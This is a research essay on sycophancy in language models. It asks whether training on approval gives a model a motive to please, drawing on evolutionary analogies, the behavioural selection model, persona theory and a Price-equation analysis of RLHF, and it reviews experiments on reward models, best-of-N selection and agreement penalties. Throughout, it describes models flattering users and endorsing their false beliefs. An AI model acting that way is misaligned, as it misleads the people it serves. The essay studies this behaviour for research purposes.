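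Proponents of this view are right to hold developers responsible for models' flattery, but that responsibility doesn't depend on whether models have motives. If a chamberlain appoints a known careerist to keep the ruler content, the careerist's ambition does not excuse the chamberlain. A motive is also not enough for blame. A three-year-old who praises her grandmother's cooking to get a biscuit has a motive, but few people would judge her as they would a government minister. Similarly, a model could want approval without deserving blame.

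How much blame developers deserve depends more on what they could have foreseen and changed. Those who rewarded agreement by accident had a better excuse before researchers documented the effect. Germani and Spitale also observe that responsibility is spread among developers, platform owners, regulators and the companies that deploy models, none of whom fully controls the outcome. This makes blame harder to divide, whether or not the models have motives.

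Germani and Spitale worry that calling models sycophantic will tempt people to teach a model not to flatter instead of examining what its training rewards. For developers these are often the same task, since changing the rewards is a way of teaching the model. The worry is more serious in public debate, where a company might describe its model as an employee who broke the rules. But an employer is responsible for what it rewards, and if training gave a model a desire for approval, its developers would be responsible for that desire as well as for the flattery.

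## The view that training can produce a motive to please

Selection can produce a motive. Natural selection explains why foxes get hungry, and hunger is still a motive. A hungry fox searches for food, tries another field if the first is empty, and stops once it has eaten. Training might likewise have given a model a desire for approval. Anyone who holds this view still has to give reasons to think that training on approval would produce a motive, since a habit might produce the same behaviour.

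### Why evolution produced appetites

Economists have asked why natural selection gave animals wants as well as reflexes. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, imagines an individual choosing among options with unknown odds, like slot machines. If it values outcomes by their expected number of offspring, it can adapt quickly to any odds, whereas a fixed habit of pulling one lever would suit only some of them. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, add that the information built up by evolution differs from the information an individual has. A long history of selection has established that food is good for animals, but only the individual knows where today's food is. An animal that wants food and uses what it knows to find it draws on both kinds of information. Approval training could work similarly if it gave a model a desire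 for approval and left it to work out what each user likes.

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, yet people want food and sex for their own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain this by the limits of what an animal can know. In their model, an animal decides whether to take an option, such as eating food that a rival is guarding. Let Δ be the true effect of eating on its chance of surviving to reproduce, δ its own estimate of that effect, and *y* the pleasure of eating, on a scale where reproductive success is worth 1. Selection favours eating when Δ > 0, but the animal eats when *y* + δ > 0. If its estimates are always right, δ equals Δ and the best value of *y* is zero, so the animal does best if it cares only about descendants.

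Suppose instead that eating would raise the animal's chance of success by 3 percentage points, but after years of plenty the animal thinks eating would lower it by 2. The animal walks away if *y* is zero but eats if *y* is 0.04, because 0.04 − 0.02 is positive, so its appetite makes up for not knowing how often famines return.

An animal therefore needs a separate appetite only where its understanding falls short. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a creature that likes sex, and knows that courtship leads to it, need not also like courtship. By the same reasoning, a model that knew nothing about raters could win their approval only through a direct tendency to agree, while a model that understood raters and wanted their approval would not need that tendency. Language models learn much about what pleases people before approval training begins, so a general desire for approval could serve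 them better than a general desire for descendants would have served early humans. This argument concerns which desires would work best, but training may not produce them.

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen's behavioural selection model, published in December 2025, is a method for predicting which motives training will favour. Its basic unit is a cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI system that affects the system's behaviour and can gain or lose influence through training. A pattern may be active only in certain situations. For example, a chatbot might contain one that makes it more likely to agree whenever a user has stated an opinion.

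A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the system's actions. One way to measure this, which Mallen offers only as an illustration, is to remove the pattern and see how far the probabilities of the actions move. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 80 per cent of users' opinions, but with only 50 per cent once researchers remove the pattern. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is then

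0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22

If further training raises the rate of agreement to 90 per cent, and removing the pattern would still lower it to 50 per cent, the divergence rises to about 0.51. In Mallen's terms, training has selected the pattern, because the pattern's influence has grown.

Mallen then traces how a pattern's actions affect its own later influence, using a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a chatbot trained on approval, a simple version has four steps:

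1. The pattern makes an agreeing answer more likely.
2. The reward model gives that answer a high score.
3. The training software strengthens the computations that contributed to the answer, including the pattern.
4. The pattern has more influence when the public uses the chatbot.

Some patterns favour a fixed response. Others, which Mallen calls X-seekers, favour whatever they predict will bring about some result X. We can often predict whether training will favour an X-seeker, without knowing what it will do, by asking whether bringing about more of X would also increase its influence. Mallen's summary is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for".

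The correlation has to hold even when the pattern shapes the chatbot's behaviour. For example, users may thank a chatbot for the same answers that the reward model scores highly. A pattern that makes the chatbot seek thanks will gain influence if the chatbot earns them by giving answers people like. If the chatbot starts getting more thanks by ending every answer with a request for them, thanks will no longer correlate with high scores, and training will stop favouring the pattern.

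Mallen's notion of a motivation is very broad. It includes a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code, and Mallen notes that any behaviour can count as seeking the action that the system takes. A fixed habit of agreeing therefore counts as a motivation to agree. This lets the model treat habits and goals in the same way, but the model can't show by itself that training produces a motive like the careerist's. It supports the conditional claim that if a chatbot already contains a pattern that works out what people will approve of and favours those answers, approval training will tend to strengthen it.

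### Different motives, the same answers

The idea that AI systems with different motives could all do well in the same training predates ChatGPT. In a 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*, Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI system to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company the child has inherited. The child can't check references and can judge candidates only by how they perform in a trial. Candidates can do well in the trial whether they want to help, want to make the child happy in the short term, or want the company's wealth for their own purposes. Cotra called those who aim at the child's short-term happiness Sycophants and used the same name for AI models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, so the word implies a motive in her usage.

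Mallen describes three families of motivations that could earn the highest possible reward:

- **Seeking reward or selection itself.** A chatbot might aim at high scores, or at keeping its influence over later behaviour. At court, this is the careerist who wants the ruler's favour.
- **Seeking something that selection makes possible.** A chatbot that wanted to persuade millions of people to eat less meat would first have to be in wide use, so it would have a reason to please its raters. An adviser might similarly flatter the ruler to keep a post from which he can get a bridge built in his home town.
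- **A patchwork of narrow motives and habits.** Saying sycophantic things to users is one of Mallen's own examples of a piece of such a patchwork. An adviser of this kind praises campaigns, laughs at the ruler's jokes and admires his horses, because each of these has gone down well before.

A sincere wish to give good advice earns less than the maximum reward whenever raters prefer a flattering answer to a better one. Mallen concludes only that such a wish is at a disadvantage, not that training will eliminate it.

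All three families lead to the same answers in training, so those answers can't show which one a model has. Cotra illustrates this with an image classifier that has learned to recognise "thneebs", an invented kind of object. If every thneeb in its training has the same shape and is red, the classifier may have learned either the shape or the colour, since either would give it a perfect record. Someone has to show it a thneeb of another colour to find out which.

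For chatbots, a change of audience could serve as the new colour. Suppose a company uses a flattering chatbot to review grant applications for a committee that wants to hear about the applications' faults. If the chatbot seeks approval and understands what the committee wants, it will start to find faults. The chatbot that wants people to eat less meat will do the same if pleasing the committee keeps it in use. A patchwork may keep praising the applications, because praise is its usual response to other people's work.

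As long as the three families predict the same training record, that record should not change an observer's relative confidence in them. If she thought a patchwork three times as likely as reward-seeking before seeing the record, she should still think so afterwards. Any reason to favour one family has to come from how motives form and spread during training.

### One general motive or many habits

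The main argument for a general motive is that it transfers to new situations. In an unfamiliar kind of conversation, a model has no suitable habit, but it may be able to work out what the user would like to hear. If it does so and scores well, training strengthens the general motive. Mallen compares this with how language models learn general patterns of text as well as memorising particular passages, since a general pattern helps with many texts and training strengthens it each time.

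A simplified calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose that a habit starts out 1,000 times as strong as a general motive to please, and that each kind of conversation multiplies by 1.5 the strength of every pattern that helps to win a high score there. A habit that helps in only one kind grows 1.5-fold. A motive that helps in every kind grows 7.6-fold if there are five kinds, which leaves it much weaker than the habit, but about 3,325-fold if there are twenty, which makes it stronger. This assumes that the model is already good at guessing what people like when training starts. If it guesses badly, the motive will do little to raise its scores and will grow slowly.

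A general motive might also take up less of the network than a long list of habits, which could make it easier to learn.

The case for a patchwork of motives and habits is that training may not be varied enough to need anything more. Developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as a fixed reward model for conversation and automatic tests for code, and a separate motive or set of habits could handle each. Responding to a cue by habit is also quicker than working out who the audience is and what they want, and a network can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces each word. Many behaviours that would be rewarded may also never occur in training because the pretrained model doesn't try them.

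The speed of a flattering response is weaker evidence against a motive than it seems, because a motive can work through habits. A practised careerist compliments the ruler without thinking about promotion until the compliments stop working.

Which of these arguments is stronger depends on where the approval comes from. A single reward model applies the same standards in every conversation, so if it gives high scores to warmth and agreement, a few habits will earn most of the reward. Clicks from millions of users reflect many different tastes, so a system can earn more by working out what each user wants than by relying on a few habits. Training on users' clicks therefore gives more reason to expect a motive to please than training on a fixed reward model does. The motive might still be confined to conversation, so that the same system wants to please people when it chats but not when it writes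 code.

### Why reward need not become the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward mainly strengthens the computations that led to it, and that few of these need to be about reward. This is a well-known objection to inferring motives from rewards. Many researchers had assumed that a system trained by reinforcement learning would come to want reward.

The essay gives the example of going out for pizza. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the restaurant is nearby" or "it will be fun to see friends". If the diner had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would grow stronger too, but he may not have been thinking about reward at all. Similarly, a robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin will mostly be processing information about rubbish and bins,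 so training strengthens that processing. Turner answers the suggestion that the robot might have been thinking about reward by saying that it might equally have been thinking about the colour of the walls.

Turner also denies that being selected for something implies having it as a goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their goal. Selection for reward also favours whatever always accompanies reward, like the green balls in Sober's sorting toy.

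Applied to chatbots, Turner's argument counts more against a desire for high scores than against a desire to please people. Pleasing people regularly accompanies a high score, much like putting rubbish in the bin. A chatbot that had learned to want pleased users would prefer a delighted user and a low score to an annoyed user and a high one, so it would not be a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. But agreement, warmth and praise also accompany high scores, so the argument gives no reason to expect a desire to please people rather than a set of habits that usually please them.

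The comparison with evolution is also weaker for language models than for robots. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that people lack a single-minded desire for descendants because their ancestors didn't know enough to pursue one successfully. A language model has already read about raters, rewards and flattery. Turner wrote in 2022 that the effects of pretraining still needed analysis. Turner also wrote that varied training might strengthen thoughts about reward across many tasks, but strengthen each task's own habits only in that task. Language models know the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws an earlier argument that systems would learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still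 predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

A reader's comment on that essay suggests an intermediate possibility. The reader thinks o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, "wants" in a weak sense to solve its task, because it sometimes tries new methods that fit its idea of a solution even though training never rewarded them. A chatbot with a similarly weak desire to please might invent kinds of flattery that no rater had scored.

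### Characters who flatter

Training, like Alchian's market, can strengthen only what is already present in some form. The persona selection model is one possible explanation of where a chatbot's first motive to please comes from. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a language model to portray many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose words the user reads. In their account, an example of how the Assistant answered is evidence of what sort of character it is.

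This view would explain some surprising results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. A person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more likely. The same training didn't have this effect when users explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the second case to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

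Suppose that raters reward the Assistant for praising a weak poem. Before this training, the model assigns a 70 per cent probability to the Assistant being a candid expert, 20 per cent to a kind friend and 10 per cent to an ambitious flatterer. If these characters would praise the poem 5, 50 and 90 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to about 16, 44 and 40 per cent. The flatterer has become four times as likely as before, although the kind friend is still slightly more likely. The friend may want to encourage the poet, while the flatterer wants to win favour, so rewarding one kind of answer can strengthen quite different motives. If the poet had asked for a comically gushing review, the praise would have been little evidence of either character.

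A system can portray a character without sharing the character's motive. An actor playing a flatterer from a script doesn't need to work out what would please anyone, but an improviser has to consider what the other person would like to hear in order to invent convincing compliments. If a chatbot portrays a flatterer as an improviser would, it has a motive, because some state inside it selects answers for the approval they are expected to bring. If it only reproduces phrases that flatterers often use, it has no such state. Marks and colleagues cite research as evidence that chatbots draw on human examples. The research found internal features that respond to sycophancy in human text and make the Assistant sycophantic when researchers inject them. This shows that the chatbot and the human examples share a representation, but not that the representation includes the human's reasons.

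Marks and colleagues also describe how a system could pursue approval without portraying any character who wants it. Training for user engagement might produce a simple mechanism, which they call a router, that selects the character each user finds most engaging. One user might get an enthusiast and another a sparring partner, and both characters could be sincere. Similarly, a chamberlain who wants to please a ruler could employ honest advisers of every opinion and admit only those the ruler will enjoy hearing. Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be crude compared with the characters, and possibly to fail in situations unlike its training.

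Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour can be explained by the characters it plays. They think longer and more intensive training after pretraining may make systems less like characters. They saw no clear sign of this during 2025, even though such training grew substantially that year.

### What selection leaves out

One reader objected that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection, which could strongly affect the motives of more capable systems. Mallen agreed in a later essay that this was an important omission and that reflection might even be the main cause of an AI system's motives. Mallen also noted that culture has shaped much of human motivation, and expects AI systems' motives to change during use if they gain better memory and communicate more with one another.

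The order of events in training can matter too. If raters penalise a chatbot's first clumsy compliments, it may stop giving compliments and never produce the subtler ones that would have scored well. It would then be stuck at a local optimum, like Alchian's grasshopper.

Reflection could weaken or strengthen a tendency to flatter. An adviser who realises that he has not disagreed with the ruler in ten years might be ashamed and begin to object. He might also decide that the ruler's favour, which he had been winning by habit, is worth having, and start to seek it deliberately. A complete record of what the ruler rewarded would not show which the adviser would do.

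## Training on approval as a selection process

The same formula describes how much more agreeable training on approval will make a model, whether the model agrees out of habit or ambition. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this formula for an idealised version of RLHF in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. It uses only each answer's probability before training and the score the reward model gives that answer, and it has the same form as an equation biologists use for natural selection.

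### Reweighting the answers

Take a single prompt in which a user states a false belief. Before training on approval, the model could give many different answers, each with some probability. These probabilities make up its base policy. Developers want higher-scoring answers, but they also want the model to stay fairly close to the base policy, since a model that drifts too far may exploit faults in the reward model. RLHF therefore usually aims to maximise

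average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the base policy

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Mallen used to measure a pattern's influence. β is the optimisation pressure. When β is small, any departure from the base policy is heavily penalised, so the model changes little. Increasing β gives reward more weight.

Suppose that training could set the probability of every answer separately. At the best setting, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires the quantity

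*r*(*y*) − (1/β) ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]

to have the same value for every answer *y*, where *r*(*y*) is the reward, π₀(*y*) the probability under the base policy and π(*y*) the probability after training. Rearranging gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

So the ideal trained policy is the base policy with each probability multiplied by a weight, e^(β*r*). *Z* is the average weight under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

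For example, suppose a model endorses the user's false belief in 30 per cent of its answers and corrects it in the other 70 per cent, and agreeing answers carry twice the weight of correcting ones. Multiplying each share by its weight gives 0.6 and 0.7, so the new rate of agreement is 0.6/1.3, or 46 per cent. Doubling β squares the weights, so agreeing answers carry four times the weight of correcting ones and the rate becomes 1.2/1.9, or 63 per cent.

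Suppose that a ruler has a hundred sincere advisers, 30 of whom think his plan is sound. He keeps all 30 supporters but only half of the 70 doubters, so 30 of the remaining 65, or 46 per cent, are in favour. A second round at the same rates leaves 30 supporters and 17 or 18 doubters, which raises the share to about 63 per cent. Nobody has changed his mind or tried to please the ruler. The numbers would be the same if all hundred were careerists and 30 had guessed the ruler's opinion correctly.

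The general formula takes one more step. Let *A* be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for any other, and let *w* be an answer's weight. The rate of agreement after training is the average of *A* × *w* divided by the average of *w*. Subtracting the original rate, which is the average of *A*, leaves

change in agreement = Cov(*A*, *w*) / average *w*

with every average taken under the base policy. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to carry more weight than others. In the example it is 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.21, and dividing by 1.3 gives the rise of 16 points from 30 to 46 per cent.

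### Price's equation and the replicator equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for the change in the average value of a trait, *z*, from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *w* is fitness, such as an individual's number of offspring, and *w̄* is average fitness. The covariance term is the effect of selection. The rest is the effect of transmission, which arises when offspring differ from their parents. *The Price equation program* (2018) explains that the transmission part is zero if individuals keep their type, and that the trait can be one that an individual either has or lacks. Under these two conditions, the equation reduces to Shapira and colleagues' formula.

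| Price's equation | Ideal training of a model | The ruler's court |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Possible answer | Adviser |
| Share of the population | Probability of the answer | Share of the posts |
| Fitness | Weight, e^(β*r*) | Chance of keeping a post |
| Trait | Endorsing the user's belief | Approving of the plan |

Inheritance is perfect in the ideal case because training changes how likely an answer is, but not its words. The advisers' opinions also pass unchanged from one round to the next as long as nobody changes their mind. If 3 of the 30 supporters stopped supporting the plan after the first round, the share in favour would be 27 out of 65, or 42 per cent instead of 46. The transmission part of the equation would account for the difference.

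*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) describes Price's equation as a form of accounting, since it can divide up a change in a population whatever caused it. Training can therefore have the equation's form without being a kind of evolution. Shapira and colleagues' result is more informative because the reward model fixes the weights before training starts, so anyone with the base policy and the scores can predict the change as well as divide it up afterwards.

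The effect of raising β gradually also has a counterpart in evolutionary theory. As β increases, the probability of each answer changes at the rate

dπ(*y*)/dβ = π(*y*) × [*r*(*y*) − *r̄*]

where *r̄* is the average reward under the current policy. This is the replicator equation, which game theorists use to describe how strategies spread through a population. An answer becomes more likely only while it scores above the current average. Suppose that mild praise scores 1 and effusive praise scores 2. Mild praise will spread while the average is below 1, then decline once effusive praise has pushed the average above 1. Like Alchian's firms, answers have to beat their actual competitors.

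Some simple learning rules also follow the replicator equation. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) gives the example of cross learning, in which an agent adjusts the probabilities of its actions according to the reward it receives. As these adjustments shrink, the agent's path approaches the one given by the equation. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) derives a discrete-time version of the equation from a method that repeatedly multiplies each option's weight by an exponential factor. But β measures pressure rather than time. Developers can choose one value for a whole training run, and the model need not pass through the ideal policies for smaller values on its way.

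None of these equations has a term for a motive. If two models gave each answer with the same probability, but one agreed 30 per cent of the time out of habit and the other did so to win approval, ideal training would change both in the same way. This is Alchian's point in mathematical form, and we can't tell from the probabilities whether a motive lay behind the original answers.

### Selection needs variation

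When every answer either agrees or doesn't, the formula becomes

change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *w̄*

where *p* is the original rate of agreement, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of agreeing and other answers. The product *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much the answers vary. It is 0.21 for a model that agrees 30 per cent of the time but only about 0.01 for one that agrees 1 per cent of the time. Doubling the weight of agreement therefore raises the rate from 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent, and it takes seven doublings to pass half. A model that never agrees will never start, whatever the pressure. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident enough in its own knowledge to ignore the user's opinion is hardly affected.

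Even a perfect judge can end up selecting flattery if the answers vary too little. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) instructed a model to endorse people's misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers to each and kept the one a scorer rated highest. When the scorer always preferred the truth, the chosen answer was still sycophantic for about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, presumably because none of the 4,096 was truthful. With the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, the figure was about three quarters.

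Models are usually already quite sycophantic when training on approval begins, so it has existing behaviour to select. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of their training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

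Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 saved versions of 30 models and found that most of the models gave way to users before any training in how to behave as an assistant. Later stages of training strengthened this tendency in some models and weakened it in others, typically by about 11 percentage points.

These results are evidence against the view, held by most of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy. They are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' formula, which describes how training changes an existing rate of agreement, not where that rate came from. However, other models wrote many of the example answers in the imitation stage, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those models had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that seems to precede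 selection may therefore be inherited from those models.

The covariance has a separate value for each prompt, so selection could also raise agreement on some prompts and lower it on others without changing the overall rate. Huang and Cai found that which questions a model gives way on under pressure depends mostly on its own later training. They tried to predict these questions for Tülu-3 8B, an open model, after accounting for how it answered without pressure. Predictions based on the version saved after its preference training removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, while those based on another model trained differently from the same base removed only 19 per cent.

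### Where the reward for agreement comes from

Training a reward model on raters' comparisons usually relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects him, can create a score gap between agreeing and correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a bias statistic as the log-odds that a rater chooses the agreeing answer, averaged across all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and data is unlimited, this statistic equals the average difference in score.

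Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer with probability two thirds in every mixed pair. The odds are 2 to 1, so agreeing answers score ln 2, or about 0.69, more than correcting ones. When β is 1, training doubles the odds of an agreeing answer. A model that agreed 30 per cent of the time before training would agree 46 per cent of the time afterwards, although raters chose the correcting answer in a third of the pairs.

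Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still get a lower average score from the reward model, because a few answers that raters strongly dislike may outweigh many that they mildly like. Suppose that nine tenths of agreeing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the other tenth are so fawning that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of these comparisons. But their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores them slightly lower on average than corrections.

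Shapira and colleagues propose two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may find supportive answers more pleasant even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief and prefer answers that agree with it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias from shared beliefs would be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

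Sharma and colleagues' earlier study gives some evidence that raters like supportive answers. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworker data, had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of winning, even with the other features held constant. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

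Crowdworkers then chose between a convincing defence of a misconception and a correction with an explanation. They were not the users who held the misconception, and they could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. This suggests another source of bias, since a well-written falsehood can persuade a rater who begins with no opinion.

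The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, though for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Some of the apparent reward for agreement is therefore a reward for fuller answers. In Sober's terms, to that extent there is selection of agreement but selection for fullness.

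The data Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined allow a weak test of the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters do this, and they preferred agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims by 23.4 points. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had to choose as if they had written the requests, preferred it by only 3.4 points. But across all kinds of claim, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the voters did. The test is weak because the two groups also saw different conversations.

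The bias can also arise without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write one set of grading instructions for the values and another for their opposites. The instructions for supportiveness favoured answers that validated users' views. A language model then scored answers using each set while a small Llama model trained on the scores. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained on the opposites. The gap widened steadily during training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 1.7 at step 500, as one would expect if selection kept working in the same direction. With 20 randomly chosen values, however, the gap was sometimes negative.

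### Measuring the reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

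Agreement had a higher average score than correction on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The figure was similar for three reward models of very different sizes, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The scores favoured correction on most prompts, so selection should have made the model less sycophantic.

They tested this with best-of-*N* selection, which draws *N* answers from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Like the ruler's dismissals, it only chooses among candidates. If 30 per cent of answers agree and these always outscore the rest, the best of four will agree 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). If scores are unrelated to agreement, the figure will stay at 30 per cent.

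As *N* grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. This result was more likely because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But it was not guaranteed, because a different model wrote the answers in this test, and best-of-*N* depends on the highest scores rather than the averages. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

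The measured gaps may partly reflect style. Telling a model to support the user tends to produce encouraging answers as well as agreeing ones, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. The public reward models were also smaller than many that companies use, so the 30 to 40 per cent figure may not apply to commercial chatbots.

Sharma and colleagues had found less consistent effects with the Claude 2 reward model. Best-of-*N* selection made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat such misattributions and to tailor feedback to the user's tastes. These mixed results are compatible with the covariance formula, because each kind of sycophancy can have its own relation to reward, which depends on the answers the model was already giving.

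### A penalty for agreement

If training increases sycophancy because agreeing answers carry too much weight, developers could reduce their scores. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that stops the rate from rising on prompts where the user is wrong:

λ = (1/β) ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

with no deduction if *m*₁ is smaller than *m*₀. In the example where agreement carries twice the weight and β is 1, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Subtracting it from the score of every agreeing answer halves their weights, and the rate stays at 30 per cent. Agreeing answers keep their order among themselves, so a clear one still beats a muddled one. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, this one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

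The penalty prevents an increase but does not reduce the initial 30 per cent. If Yang and colleagues are right about how early sycophancy appears, most of the sycophancy would remain. A separate penalty for each prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This holds the average rate steady, though agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

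Developers would also need to know which users are wrong and which answers agree with them. Agreement can be hard to detect when an answer implies it by leaving something out, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn the forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

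### What the ideal case leaves out

The calculation assumes that training reaches the best possible policy exactly, and linking the result to raters also assumes that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons. Real training only approximates these conditions. Raters' choices also may not fit the Bradley–Terry assumption. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the bias statistic shows raters favouring agreement, but the best-fitting reward model gives agreement a lower score.

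Average scores reliably predict the direction of change only when optimisation pressure is weak. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine tenths of corrections score 0 and the rest score 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. Under weak pressure (β = 0.5), a model that starts at 30 per cent agreement moves to 34 per cent. Under strong pressure (β = 2), the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, and agreement falls to 7 per cent. Conversely, if a few agreeing answers score exceptionally well, stronger training may produce sycophancy where weaker training reduced it.

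The ideal case also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case that the prompt-by-prompt calculation doesn't explain. In the preference data for OLMo 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6 per cent of the time. Yet after training on these data, the model abandoned correct answers 32 per cent of the time when challenged, up from 12 per cent.

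For half of the data, a large model had written all the preferred answers and a small one all the rejected answers. When challenged, the large model gave way 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on this half alone gave way 35 per cent of the time, but the rate fell to 0.6 per cent when Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred. The trained model had learned a tendency that appeared in hardly any of the individual comparisons. The size of the measured effect depends on the test. Yang and colleagues challenged OLMo 3's answers to mathematical and medical questions and found a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage of training.

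## How model training and product markets compare with selection among firms

In Alchian's market, when firms that use too much labour close, the industry's average use of labour falls even if no surviving firm changes its methods. In gradient training, the usual way to train a language model, developers instead edit a single set of weights many thousands of times. The model that agrees with users at the end is the same one that used to correct them, with some of its weights altered. The ideal calculation of RLHF leaves out this editing, because it treats possible answers as a population and ignores the network that produces them.

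### Removing firms and editing weights

Training also uses more information than a market does. When a firm goes bankrupt, its rivals learn that it failed, but not which of its practices to change or by how much. In gradient training, software uses the scored answers to calculate whether a small increase in each weight would make high-scoring answers more likely, then adjusts all the weights together. To match this process, the ruler would need a tutor who met with one adviser after every council and corrected each step of reasoning that had led to an unwelcome remark.

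Developers can also train a model in a way that is closer to a market, using a method called evolution strategies. They make copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, score each copy, and move the original towards the copies that did well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) likens reinforcement learning to conditioning and this method to natural selection, because variation comes before selection. The comparison with natural selection is imperfect because the method combines the random changes, weighted by score, instead of keeping the winning copy.

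Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained the same small model with evolution strategies and with a gradient method. Its accuracy on an arithmetic game rose from 20.5 per cent to 75.1 per cent with evolution strategies and 74.5 per cent with the gradient method. But evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far and changed nearly all of them, while the gradient method left 88 per cent almost unchanged. After training on three more tasks, the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3 per cent with the gradient method.

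Hoy and colleagues explain the difference by random drift. Most directions of change in the weights hardly affect the task, so scoring doesn't limit movement along them, and the weights drift a little further each round. They didn't test sycophancy, but training could likewise have changed one of two equally agreeable models much more than the other on subjects that nobody scored.

### Whose traits does selection explain?

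Sober held that selection explains only what populations are like. Neander replied that it can also help explain an individual's traits, because selection is cumulative and earlier rounds affect which traits can arise later.

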